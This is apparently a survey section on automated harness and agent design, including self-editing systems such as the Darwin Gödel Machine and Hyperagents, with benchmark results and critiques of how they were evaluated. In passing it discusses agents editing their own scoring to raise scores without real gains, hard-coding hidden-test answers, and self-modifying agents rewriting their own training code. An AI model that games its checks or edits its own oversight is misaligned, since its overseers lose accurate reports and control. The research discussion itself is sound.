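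The second task was olympiad maths, with a collection of about 535,000 solved problems from which the harness could retrieve similar examples. The search produced a program that sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and uses a different retrieval rule for each. On 200 new problems, the program raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Plain keyword search, a much simpler method, reached 37.5%, only 1.3 points lower.

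The third was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The search began with two existing harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, one of the strongest open ones. With Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 76.4%, above Terminus-KIRA's 74.7% but below the 81.8% of ForgeCode, the highest entry. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness scored 37.6%, ahead of the previous best of 35.5%.

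These gains amount to about two tasks each, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to run the search and to measure its results. They argue that this is standard practice on Terminal-Bench and that setting tasks aside would have weakened the search too much. They also checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but reusing the tasks still inflates the score.

The records of the Terminal-Bench search show how the designer used the logs. Its first two harnesses combined bug fixes with a rewritten prompt, and both scored about six points below the starting point. The designer noticed that both used the new prompt and guessed that its cleanup instructions were making agents delete files they still needed. It then tested the bug fixes with the original prompt, and the score was only 1.1 points below the starting point. After three more failures, it stopped changing how the agent worked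 and added about 80 lines that list the available files, programming languages and tools before the agent starts. The resulting harness was the best of the run, and it saves the agent two to four turns of exploration.

Lee and colleagues tested only Claude Code as the designer. *HERO* (2026) later ran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the designer. It generated three harnesses per iteration and stopped after 4 to 11 iterations, when the budget for test runs ran out.

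### Small edits and regression tests

Meta-Harness relies on a powerful outside model to design the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) instead trains a single 8-billion-parameter model to edit the harness and solve the tasks, and reports comparable results on Lee and colleagues' text classification task. *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither training nor an outside designer. The model that solves the tasks also proposes changes to its own harness, in three stages.

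1. **Find failure patterns.** The system runs the model on one set of tasks, the held-in set, and labels each failure with what the benchmark's checker rejected, what the agent did to cause it, and the more general weakness behind it. It groups failures whose labels match exactly.
2. **Propose small edits.** The model reads these groups, along with successful behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier edits. It proposes several different edits, each aimed at one weakness.
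3. **Run regression tests.** The system tests each edited harness on the held-in tasks and on a held-out set whose logs the model never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one, then merges the accepted edits.

The starting harness was deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and ran each task twice with every harness.

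| Model | Held-in tasks: before → after | Held-out tasks: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

One edit for MiniMax M2.5 illustrates the whole process. The agent had to count the tokens in the science part of a dataset and write the total to a file. It found the information it needed but kept exploring the dataset until time ran out, so the checker had no file to read. The underlying weakness was that the agent explored for too long without producing the required output.

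The agent's instructions in the original harness were to begin by inspecting its workspace and finding the smallest relevant thing to edit. The proposed edit changed them to identifying the required output file and creating a first version as early as possible. This edit passed the regression tests and stayed in the final harness, along with one for handling structured tool output and one that redirects the agent after too many tool calls. With the edited harness, the agent found the science data, calculated the total, wrote the file and read it back to check it. This fits the diagnosis, but one success after one failure could also be luck, and the edit that redirects the agent may have helped.

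The held-out gains are less certain than they look. The percentages imply 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax improved from 17 passes to 26 out of 42, and the other two models each gained six passes. Results on the held-out tasks also helped determine which edits were accepted, so these tasks are not a fresh test. If every attempt were independent, an edit that did nothing would still meet the acceptance rule by chance about 28% of the time.

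Results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the gains are all noise. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% across 180 tasks. Its new harness had two main rules: read every page of a list before changing any records, and don't submit a written answer when the task only requires an action. The first rule is useful in many apps, but the second partly reflects a convention of the benchmark. An engineer could have put both in the original prompt, so a large gain over a minimal harness doesn't show that the method can beat a good hand-built one. On 100 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 gained only 3.5 points, although Qwen3.5 gained 22.

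The model proposes edits while running inside its current harness, so an accepted edit can also change how the model designs the next one. This kind of self-modification is the central idea of an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The methods report their costs in different units, so the last column doesn't rank them.

| Method | What it searches | Feedback to the designer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
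| Meta Agent Search | Whole agent programs | Earlier code and scores | $300 to $500 per run, including final tests |
| AFlow | Prompts, ready-made blocks and the code joining them | Scores, effects of past changes, logs of answers | About $44 in one reported search |
| AgentSquare | Combinations of modules | Measured and predicted scores | Fewer test runs, because of the predictor |
| MaAS | An architecture for each question | Results on training questions | Training on questions with known answers |
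| Weak-for-Strong | Workflows in Python | Accuracy and examples of errors | Training a small designer, plus test runs |
| ScoreFlow | Workflows | Scores that rank workflows | Training the designer, plus test runs |
| Meta-Harness | Whole harness programs | Earlier code, scores and full logs | About 60 harness tests over a few hours |
| Self-Harness | Small edits to a harness | Grouped failures, successes and past edits | 128 task attempts per edit on Terminal-Bench |

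## Can an agent redesign the code that does the designing?

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, if it first proves that the rewrite helps. Researchers have since built agents that edit their own code, but they test whether a rewrite helps instead of requiring a proof.

### The Gödel machine

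A Gödel machine starts with axioms (statements it treats as true) about its hardware, its original code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and a utility function that measures how well it is doing. Its proof searcher generates new programs, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the new program will increase utility, the machine switches. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber uses the same technique to let the axioms describe the program that contains them.

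The proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. In an overview of AI's history and prospects, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber adds that the machine can be designed so that every rewrite is globally optimal as measured by the utility function, even one that deletes the proof searcher. A search that keeps whichever version scores higher does not guarantee this.

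Nobody knows how to produce these proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Whether a tool for running tests helps depends on how the model was trained and what the task is, and a tool made for one setting may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, we would need axioms from which we could derive how a network with billions of weights will respond to it on tasks that nobody has set yet. Schmidhuber's own claim is limited to improvements that can be proved useful, and without such proofs a Gödel machine would run its original code forever.

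### Testing instead of proving

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called the seed improver, which uses a language model to improve other pieces of code. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û measures how much an improver helps on a set of other tasks. Each improver receives its own code and returns a new version that should score higher on û. Zelikman and colleagues expect that if an improver is good at improving ordinary solutions, it will also be good at improving itself. They found that the model made real improvements less often when given an English description of the scoring function instead of its source code.

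*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, removes the separate improver. Their system, SICA, is a coding agent that fixes software bugs and edits its own full codebase to improve its score, speed and cost. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

Coding is a natural place to try this because an agent is made of code, so an agent that becomes a better programmer may also become better at reprogramming itself. That assumption is plausible, but the benchmark score doesn't test it directly.

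### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, combines self-editing with an archive like the one in Meta Agent Search. It begins with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a tool that can view or overwrite only whole files. The agent edits itself using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A run lasts 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent in five steps.

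1. The search program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the format in which programmers report bugs and request features.
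3. The parent receives this issue as a programming task on its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The search program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child passes this stage, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The search program discards all other children.

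The chance of picking agent i as a parent is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four children, one that scores 40% and has none, and the starting agent, which scores 20% and has two. Their chances are about 26%, 70% and 4%. The rule prefers the 40% agent because the search has already tried four variations on the best one. Every agent below a perfect score keeps some chance, so the search can return to an old design many iterations later.

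On SWE-bench, the line of descent that led to the best agent includes two children, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that discarded every weaker child would have ended this line at iteration 4.

### What it found

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% probably reflects both luck and changes that suited the search tasks in particular.

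The SWE-bench result has no such check, because the same tasks guided the search and measured its outcome. All 200 tasks also come from the Python projects Django, Sphinx and Astropy. They don't seem unusually easy, though, since OpenHands, a human-designed coding agent, scored 51.0% on them and 53.0% on all of SWE-bench Verified with the same model. The search started from a very basic agent and ended about level with the best open-source design whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced at the time, but closed systems scored higher.

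An engineer would recognise the changes. One edit let the agent view chosen lines of a file, and another let it replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. A third made the agent start again, up to a limit of three attempts, if its proposed fix was empty or changed only test files. Later versions made several complete attempts and used a model to choose the best. These last changes make an agent more expensive to run, which complicates the comparison with the starting agent.

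One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $300 to $500 for Meta Agent Search. Testing explains much of the difference. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so children that could still edit code would cost roughly $14,000, not counting the longer tests. Running one on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

### Does the self-editing matter?

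Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one version, the starting agent makes every edit, so the editor doesn't improve along with the agents, as in Meta Agent Search. Another version has no archive and always builds on the latest working agent. A third, which they call "greedy", keeps the archive but always picks the best agent as the parent. They describe this as SICA's approach.

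| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the search improved the SWE-bench score by 3 points and did not improve the Polyglot score, because one bad edit damages the only agent that can make the next edit.

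The search gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench even with an editor that never improves. Self-editing is associated with the other 11 points, and with 10 points on Polyglot, or five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point difference. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the reduced versions or on SWE-bench.

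A run without self-editing, or without the archive, cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half the cost of the full system. All the versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the full system produced more working agents, which meant more testing. With another $12,000, the version without self-editing could have run for many more iterations. Its gains had tapered off by the end of its run, so this might not have closed the gap, but nobody tried it.

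The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the editors improved. It was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. The full system's editors therefore broke their own code less often. These percentages don't measure whether the editors' ideas for improvements were any better, and most of those ideas came from o1 anyway.

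### What stayed fixed

The agents could not change several parts of the loop:

- the weights of the foundation models
- o1's diagnosis step, including its prompt
- the rule for choosing parents and the rule for admitting agents to the archive
- the tasks, the tests and the thresholds for further testing

The diagnosis prompt contains a lot of human-written advice, including a warning about loops that might never end, a note that the agent chooses tools well without being forced to use them, and a request for tools that work on any repository. In principle, an agent that can edit any code could also rewrite the scripts that train its model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later work because training a foundation model takes so much computation.

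The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and kept every version so that people could review the changes. They also read the logs and edits for signs that agents had hard-coded answers from the hidden tests that o1 could see, and found none.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's score to decide whether it would make a good parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) questions this rule because an agent's ability to solve benchmark tasks can differ from its ability to produce better agents, which the paper calls "metaproductivity". For example, a long prompt of advice about common bugs might raise an agent's score but leave its children with little to build on. Better logging might not raise the agent's score at first, but it could help its descendants find their mistakes.

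Wang, Piękos and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system's name refers to Julian Huxley, the biologist who introduced the concept. Clade metaproductivity combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants into one measure of its potential as a parent.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 15 and 12. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would pick A almost twice as often as B, because it depends on how many children an agent has but not on how well they do. Pooling the results in each clade (an agent and its descendants) gives A 57 successes out of 180, or 32%, and B 93 out of 180, or 52%, so B is clearly the better parent on this measure.

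Early in a search, most agents have few descendants, so the estimates are poor. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine handles this with Thompson sampling. For each clade, the program keeps a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the clade's true success rate. It draws one random value from each distribution and creates a new child from the agent with the highest draw. With 93 successes in 180 attempts, B's draws would mostly fall within 4 points of 52%. For a new clade with 5 successes in 10 attempts, they would mostly fall within 14 points of 50%. The new clade's draw would often be higher than B's, so the search would collect more data on it.

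A pooled success rate undervalues an agent with nine poor descendants and one excellent one, because a search needs only one excellent agent to succeed.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also connect their measure to the Gödel machine proposed by Schmidhuber, a co-author of their paper. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, their first theorem shows that a program with access to the true clade metaproductivity could simulate a Gödel machine, under assumptions that the survey calls reasonable. Intuitively, a Gödel machine needs a proof to determine whether a rewrite will lead to better results in the long run, and a perfectly accurate measure of how well an agent's descendants will perform would provide this information without one.

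But the true value depends on agents that don't exist yet, so the actual system estimates it from the few descendants produced so far. The theorem doesn't establish how well a search based on these estimates will perform. It supports the choice of what to measure, but evidence that the system works still has to come from experiments.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) presents a way to improve coding agents through what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution". When a single agent fails a task, the cause could be its prompt, its tools or bad luck. If a closely related agent passes the same task, the differences between their code and logs narrow down the possible causes. The comparison is most useful between agents that differ by one edit, since distant relatives differ in many ways. Even then, one pass and one failure may be due to the model's randomness, so a search would need to repeat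 the attempts before relying on the comparison.

### One program for the task and the improvement

All of these systems work best when the task is programming. If an agent's task were writing poetry, becoming a better poet wouldn't make it better at editing its own code. One could add a separate meta agent to do the editing, and another to improve the meta agent, but there would always be a top level that nothing improves.

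In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the two jobs in one program instead. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. They kept the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine but removed o1's fixed diagnosis step, so each meta agent decides what to improve. The first meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it can look up previous test results and how many iterations remain. The first task agent makes one model call and returns the reply.

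The first test was on Polyglot, with the same settings as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over 80 iterations, the hyperagents' median score across five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains were similar, at 18 and 17 percentage points, although hyperagents didn't have the diagnosis prompt that people had written specifically for coding.

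Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then ran hyperagents for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The robot learns from these scores. Its goal was to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test.

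The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
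| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review greatly overstates what the agents learned about papers. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the required format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Accepting or rejecting papers by coin toss would be right about half the time. A fairer comparison is with the hand-designed reviewer from *The AI Scientist-v2*, a system for automated research, which scored 0.630. The hyperagents' median of 0.710 is higher, but their confidence interval includes 0.630.

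The format problem also affects the reduced versions. A median of zero on a yes-or-no question means that in most runs the search never produced an agent that could submit a valid answer. So when the first meta agent made every edit, it failed at a basic step in software engineering, and its score is weak evidence of how well it could have designed a reviewer. The two tasks were also linked, because an agent that failed the initial tests on one task was not tested further on either.

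Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the version with the fixed meta agent as a replication of the approach in Meta Agent Search. The replication is weak, because Hu and colleagues gave their meta agent a framework, advice about common coding mistakes and two rounds of review, whereas the fixed meta agent had a single line of instruction. The result shows that a meta agent that starts with almost nothing gets much further if it can improve itself, but not that it would beat a meta agent that people had designed with care.

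Robot reward design is a better test, since the starting agent sometimes produced a reward function that worked. The hand-designed solution, which scores 0.348, rewards the robot directly for the height of its body. Hyperagents scored slightly higher, with a confidence interval just above 0.348. The robots they trained nearly always learned to jump. Under the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, many learned only to stand tall, a local optimum that earns a steady reward but never raises the body as high as a jump does.

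That hand-adapted version is also the most informative comparison overall. People rewrote its diagnosis prompt to suit the new tasks, and this alone raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on paper review from 0.0 to 0.590. Hyperagents scored higher than it did on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. These results show that self-editing can adapt the improvement process about as well as people did.

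### What the hyperagents wrote

The edits to the task agents went beyond rewording prompts. For paper review, early versions prompted the model to be rigorous, while later ones used several stages with checklists and explicit decision rules. For the robots, the hyperagents built up a file of valid variable names and sensible reward sizes, which stopped the reward functions from crashing.

They also added tools for their own use, including a tracker that records every generation's score and compares the average of the last five with that of the five before, and a memory where each meta agent leaves notes for later ones. In one run, a meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but accepted only a quarter of the papers, while generation 64 was more balanced and 61% accurate. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. In the next note,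 a meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65. A note three minutes later described a corrected prompt, with clearer rules for rejection and a target accuracy of 62% to 64%.

Researchers keep similar notes. These agents built their record themselves, whereas in Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues gave their designer much the same information by saving the logs of every test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether these additions help on a new task and, separately, whether they speed up later improvements.

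Even a hyperagent can edit only part of the system.

| Part of the system | Meta Agent Search | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code that makes the edits | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Instructions on how to find improvements | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing a parent | None; the meta agent sees the whole archive | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
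| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. They never let the agents edit the scoring, partly because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better at the task.

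## Do the discovered designs work on other tasks and other models?

A search ends with a design that scored well on certain tasks with a certain model. People may want to reuse that design on new tasks of the same kind, on a different kind of task, or with a different model. Success in one of these cases doesn't guarantee success in the others. For example, a program that retrieves similar maths problems might help on every maths exam but not with software bugs. An instruction that stops one model from giving up early might make a more persistent model waste time.

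Automated design also costs more if the designs it finds don't transfer to other tasks and models. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. If the resulting agent works only on those tasks with that model, its users need another search whenever the tasks or the model changes.

### Agents from school maths on other tasks

Hu and colleagues took the top three agents from their search on MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, and ran them unchanged on seven other benchmarks. The agents still used GPT-3.5, so only the tasks changed. The middle column gives the score of the best of the seven hand-designed agents on each benchmark.

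| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | The three agents found on MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (used in the search) | 39.0 | 47.4 to 53.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths in English) | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 78.5 | 80.6 to 82.6 |
| ASDiv (simple word problems) | 89.2 | 89.8 to 91.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 |
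| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 28.6 to 29.9 |

The largest gains are on the benchmarks most like the original, MGSM, which consists of GSM8K questions translated into other languages. The hand-designed agents already scored well on SVAMP and ASDiv, so there was less room for improvement.

The GSM8K baselines look low. GPT-3.5 scored 34.9% with step-by-step reasoning, whereas PaLM-540B, an older model, scored 56.5% in 2022 with eight worked examples in its prompt. Something in Hu and colleagues' framework, such as the fixed format for replies, may have lowered the scores of the simple agents more than those of the elaborate ones, which get several chances at a good answer. If so, part of the gain would disappear in a different framework.

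Hu and colleagues were more surprised by the results outside maths. On DROP, all three maths agents beat the best hand-designed agent by at least 4.6 points. But DROP questions often involve counting or comparing numbers in a passage, so rechecking arithmetic could help there too. The agent from the search on DROP itself scored 79.4, so the maths agents achieved less than half the gain from a dedicated search.

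On MMLU, one of the three maths agents scored above the best hand-designed agent and two scored below it. On GPQA, all three scored below it. All these differences are within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues say the maths agents outperform the hand-designed ones on MMLU and match them on GPQA, but it is fairer to call both results ties.

### Harnesses that fit one benchmark

These benchmarks all consist of short questions. Tasks with files and tools have many more features that a search can exploit, such as the format of the documents or how the grader awards marks. A harness that exploits them overfits, meaning its benchmark score rises but the agent gets no better at the underlying work.

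*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harnesses evolved on Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, also work on other tasks. In Harvey LAB, the agent receives a folder of documents and must write the requested files, which a judging model marks against 20 to 100 criteria per task. Five automated methods, including Meta-Harness, each evolved a harness on 120 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They had the same starting harness and the same limit on how many candidates they could test. The paper then tested the resulting harnesses on 40 legal tasks that no search had used and on three other benchmarks of office work, JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

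| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods improved scores on the new legal tasks, by 1.6 to 2.3 points. On the other benchmarks, only RRSI gained more than a point, and two methods did worse than the harness they started from. Someone who tested only on held-out tasks from the same benchmark would have concluded that all five harnesses were general.

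The contents of the harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word procedure that tells the agent a grader will mark its file against a strict list. The procedure then has the agent cover headings such as citation, severity and recommended fix, which restate the legal benchmark's marking scheme. TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which apply only to documents with tracked changes. On tasks without such documents, the model reads those 1,000 words every time for no benefit. Neither harness names a particular task, so a simple check for leaked answers would miss the problem.

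Meta-Harness also did badly on security tasks, where an agent has to write code that both works and is safe. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that a harness evolved by Meta-Harness on one security benchmark lowered the score on another, from 46.7% to 36.7% on SecRepoBench and from 42.9% to 39.3% on BaxBench. These percentages fit test sets of only 30 and 28 tasks, which would make the drops three tasks and one task.

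*Harmony Harness* introduces a system that separates general components from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. The harness evolved on BaxBench gained 23.3 points on SecRepoBench, and the one evolved on SecRepoBench gained 14.2 points on BaxBench. In a larger test of 357 short functions, the BaxBench harness also raised scores for C and C++ by about 14 points each, although BaxBench contains neither language.

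Sometimes the gains carry over poorly even to new tasks from the same benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran AHE on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found limited generalisation to tasks outside the search. Each search had only five rounds, with one attempt at each task per round, so the result may not apply to longer searches.

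### How RRSI restrains the search

RRSI stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. In machine learning, regularisation means limiting a model so that it fits the general pattern in its training data and not the noise. Xia, Han and colleagues apply this idea to harness edits. RRSI lets the search edit any part of the harness, but restricts which edits are tried and kept in each round.

1. A model summarises the current harness's failures, and a proposer writes candidate harnesses. Each candidate may contain only a few separate edits, and the limit falls as the search goes on.
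2. The proposer sees every earlier edit, along with its effect on score and cost. If three rounds bring no clear progress, one of the two candidates has to change a part of the harness that the search hasn't yet tried changing.
3. A critic reads the code changes before any test. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark, and edits that add code with no function.
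4. The search program tests the remaining candidates on all the search tasks and decides whether one should replace the current harness.
5. If edits to some part of the harness have brought no gain in the last four or five rounds, the proposer receives instructions to delete what they added.

The limit on edits in round t of a search with T rounds is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1 + \cos(\pi t / T)}{2}$$

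rounded to a whole number. In the coding runs it starts at four and falls to one. Early candidates can therefore combine several changes that only work together, while the effect of a late candidate is easy to attribute to its single edit.

The rule for accepting a candidate depends on how noisy the scores are. Before the search, Xia, Han and colleagues run the starting harness repeatedly without changing it. On Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks and two attempts at each, they put the noise at three passes out of 178. A candidate may not score more than three passes below the best result so far. If it gains more than three passes over the current harness, it may also use more tokens, up to

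$$\Delta C \le 10\% + 25\% \times (\text{additional passes})$$

where ΔC is the increase in tokens. A candidate that gained seven passes could therefore use up to 185% more tokens, and the program accepted one that used 130% more. In the first round, it rejected a reminder to verify the work, which gained three passes and used 26% more tokens. A gain of three passes could be noise, and a coding candidate within the noise has to save tokens or introduce a new kind of component.

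On the legal tasks, RRSI tested 32 candidates over 20 rounds and accepted four edits. One is an instruction to check the coverage and depth of the work before finishing. The other three are small programs that read the finished file and report problems, such as a figure in the source documents that is missing from the output. These checks are useful for almost any written report.

Xia, Han and colleagues ran separate searches for coding, office work and engineering design.

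| Benchmark used in the search | Gain there | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +6.0 | SWE-bench Verified +1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Gemini 3.5 Flash | +14.1 | SWE-bench Verified +2.2 |
| Harvey LAB | +1.1 | JobBench +4.7, GDPval +3.5, APEX-Agents +3.7 |
| EngDesign | +4.9 | Frontier-Eng +4.3 |

In coding, most of the gain was limited to the benchmark used in the search, especially with Gemini. The legal harness gained more on other benchmarks than on the one used in its search, probably because its score on that one started at 89.4 and had little room to improve. A judging model also graded most of the office work, so the legal harness might have been tuned to what judging models reward. Simulators graded the engineering tasks, so persuasive writing can't explain the gain there.

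The evidence for these gains is stronger than usual in this field. With Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero on each of the five other benchmarks. Xia, Han and colleagues repeated every search with Opus, and the scores on the five benchmarks changed by at most 0.6 points. When they removed all restrictions, the score on the legal search tasks rose to 92.8, but the average on the other office benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3. So the restrictions seem to have prevented overfitting.

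RRSI's legal harness used 2.42 million tokens per task, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness, so extra computation may explain part of its gain. Xia, Han and colleagues also tested each harness only within its own field, and didn't try the coding harness on legal work, for example.

### Breaking what already works

Later in 2026, a different team tested RRSI on other tasks and got a weaker result. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses on 100 software engineering tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks. The two sets share no code repositories. The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the starting harness was Mini-SWE-Agent.

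They counted both the failures that a new harness turned into successes and the successes that it turned into failures.

| Method | Score on DeepSWE | Failures rescued (points) | Successes lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

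The methods rescued similar numbers of failures. They differed mainly in how many successes they lost, which matters more as the starting agent gets better. If p is the share of tasks that the agent already solves, r the share of failures that the new harness rescues, and q the share of successes that it breaks, then the change in score is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q$$

Suppose a new harness solves half of the tasks an agent failed with its old one. If the agent had solved 20% of tasks, its score would rise even if the new harness failed all of those. If it had solved 73.2%, as here, its score would fall if the new harness failed more than about 18% of the tasks it had solved. In this test, Meta-Harness solved 47% of the tasks the agent had failed but failed 23% of those it had solved. Some of these changes would happen by chance even if the same harness ran twice, but the arithmetic shows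 why a harness that greatly improves on a minimal one may not improve on a good one.

TransHarness is designed to intervene only when the agent needs help. It compares a successful and a failed run on the same task, and a model writes a rule consisting of a trigger that detects a situation and advice about what to check. The program replays the trigger on recorded runs of other tasks and discards rules that fire almost everywhere or that fire more often on successful runs than on failed ones. In a separate step, a model then removes advice that depends on the solution to the original task.

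The test was not entirely fair to RRSI because it used a candidate that had failed RRSI's own acceptance rule. No candidate passed, so Xia, Wang and colleagues tested the one that scored highest in the search. Under the rule, RRSI would have kept the starting harness and scored 73.2. This suggests that RRSI returns no new design when it finds no clear improvement, but also that its success on other benchmarks doesn't guarantee it will find an improvement.

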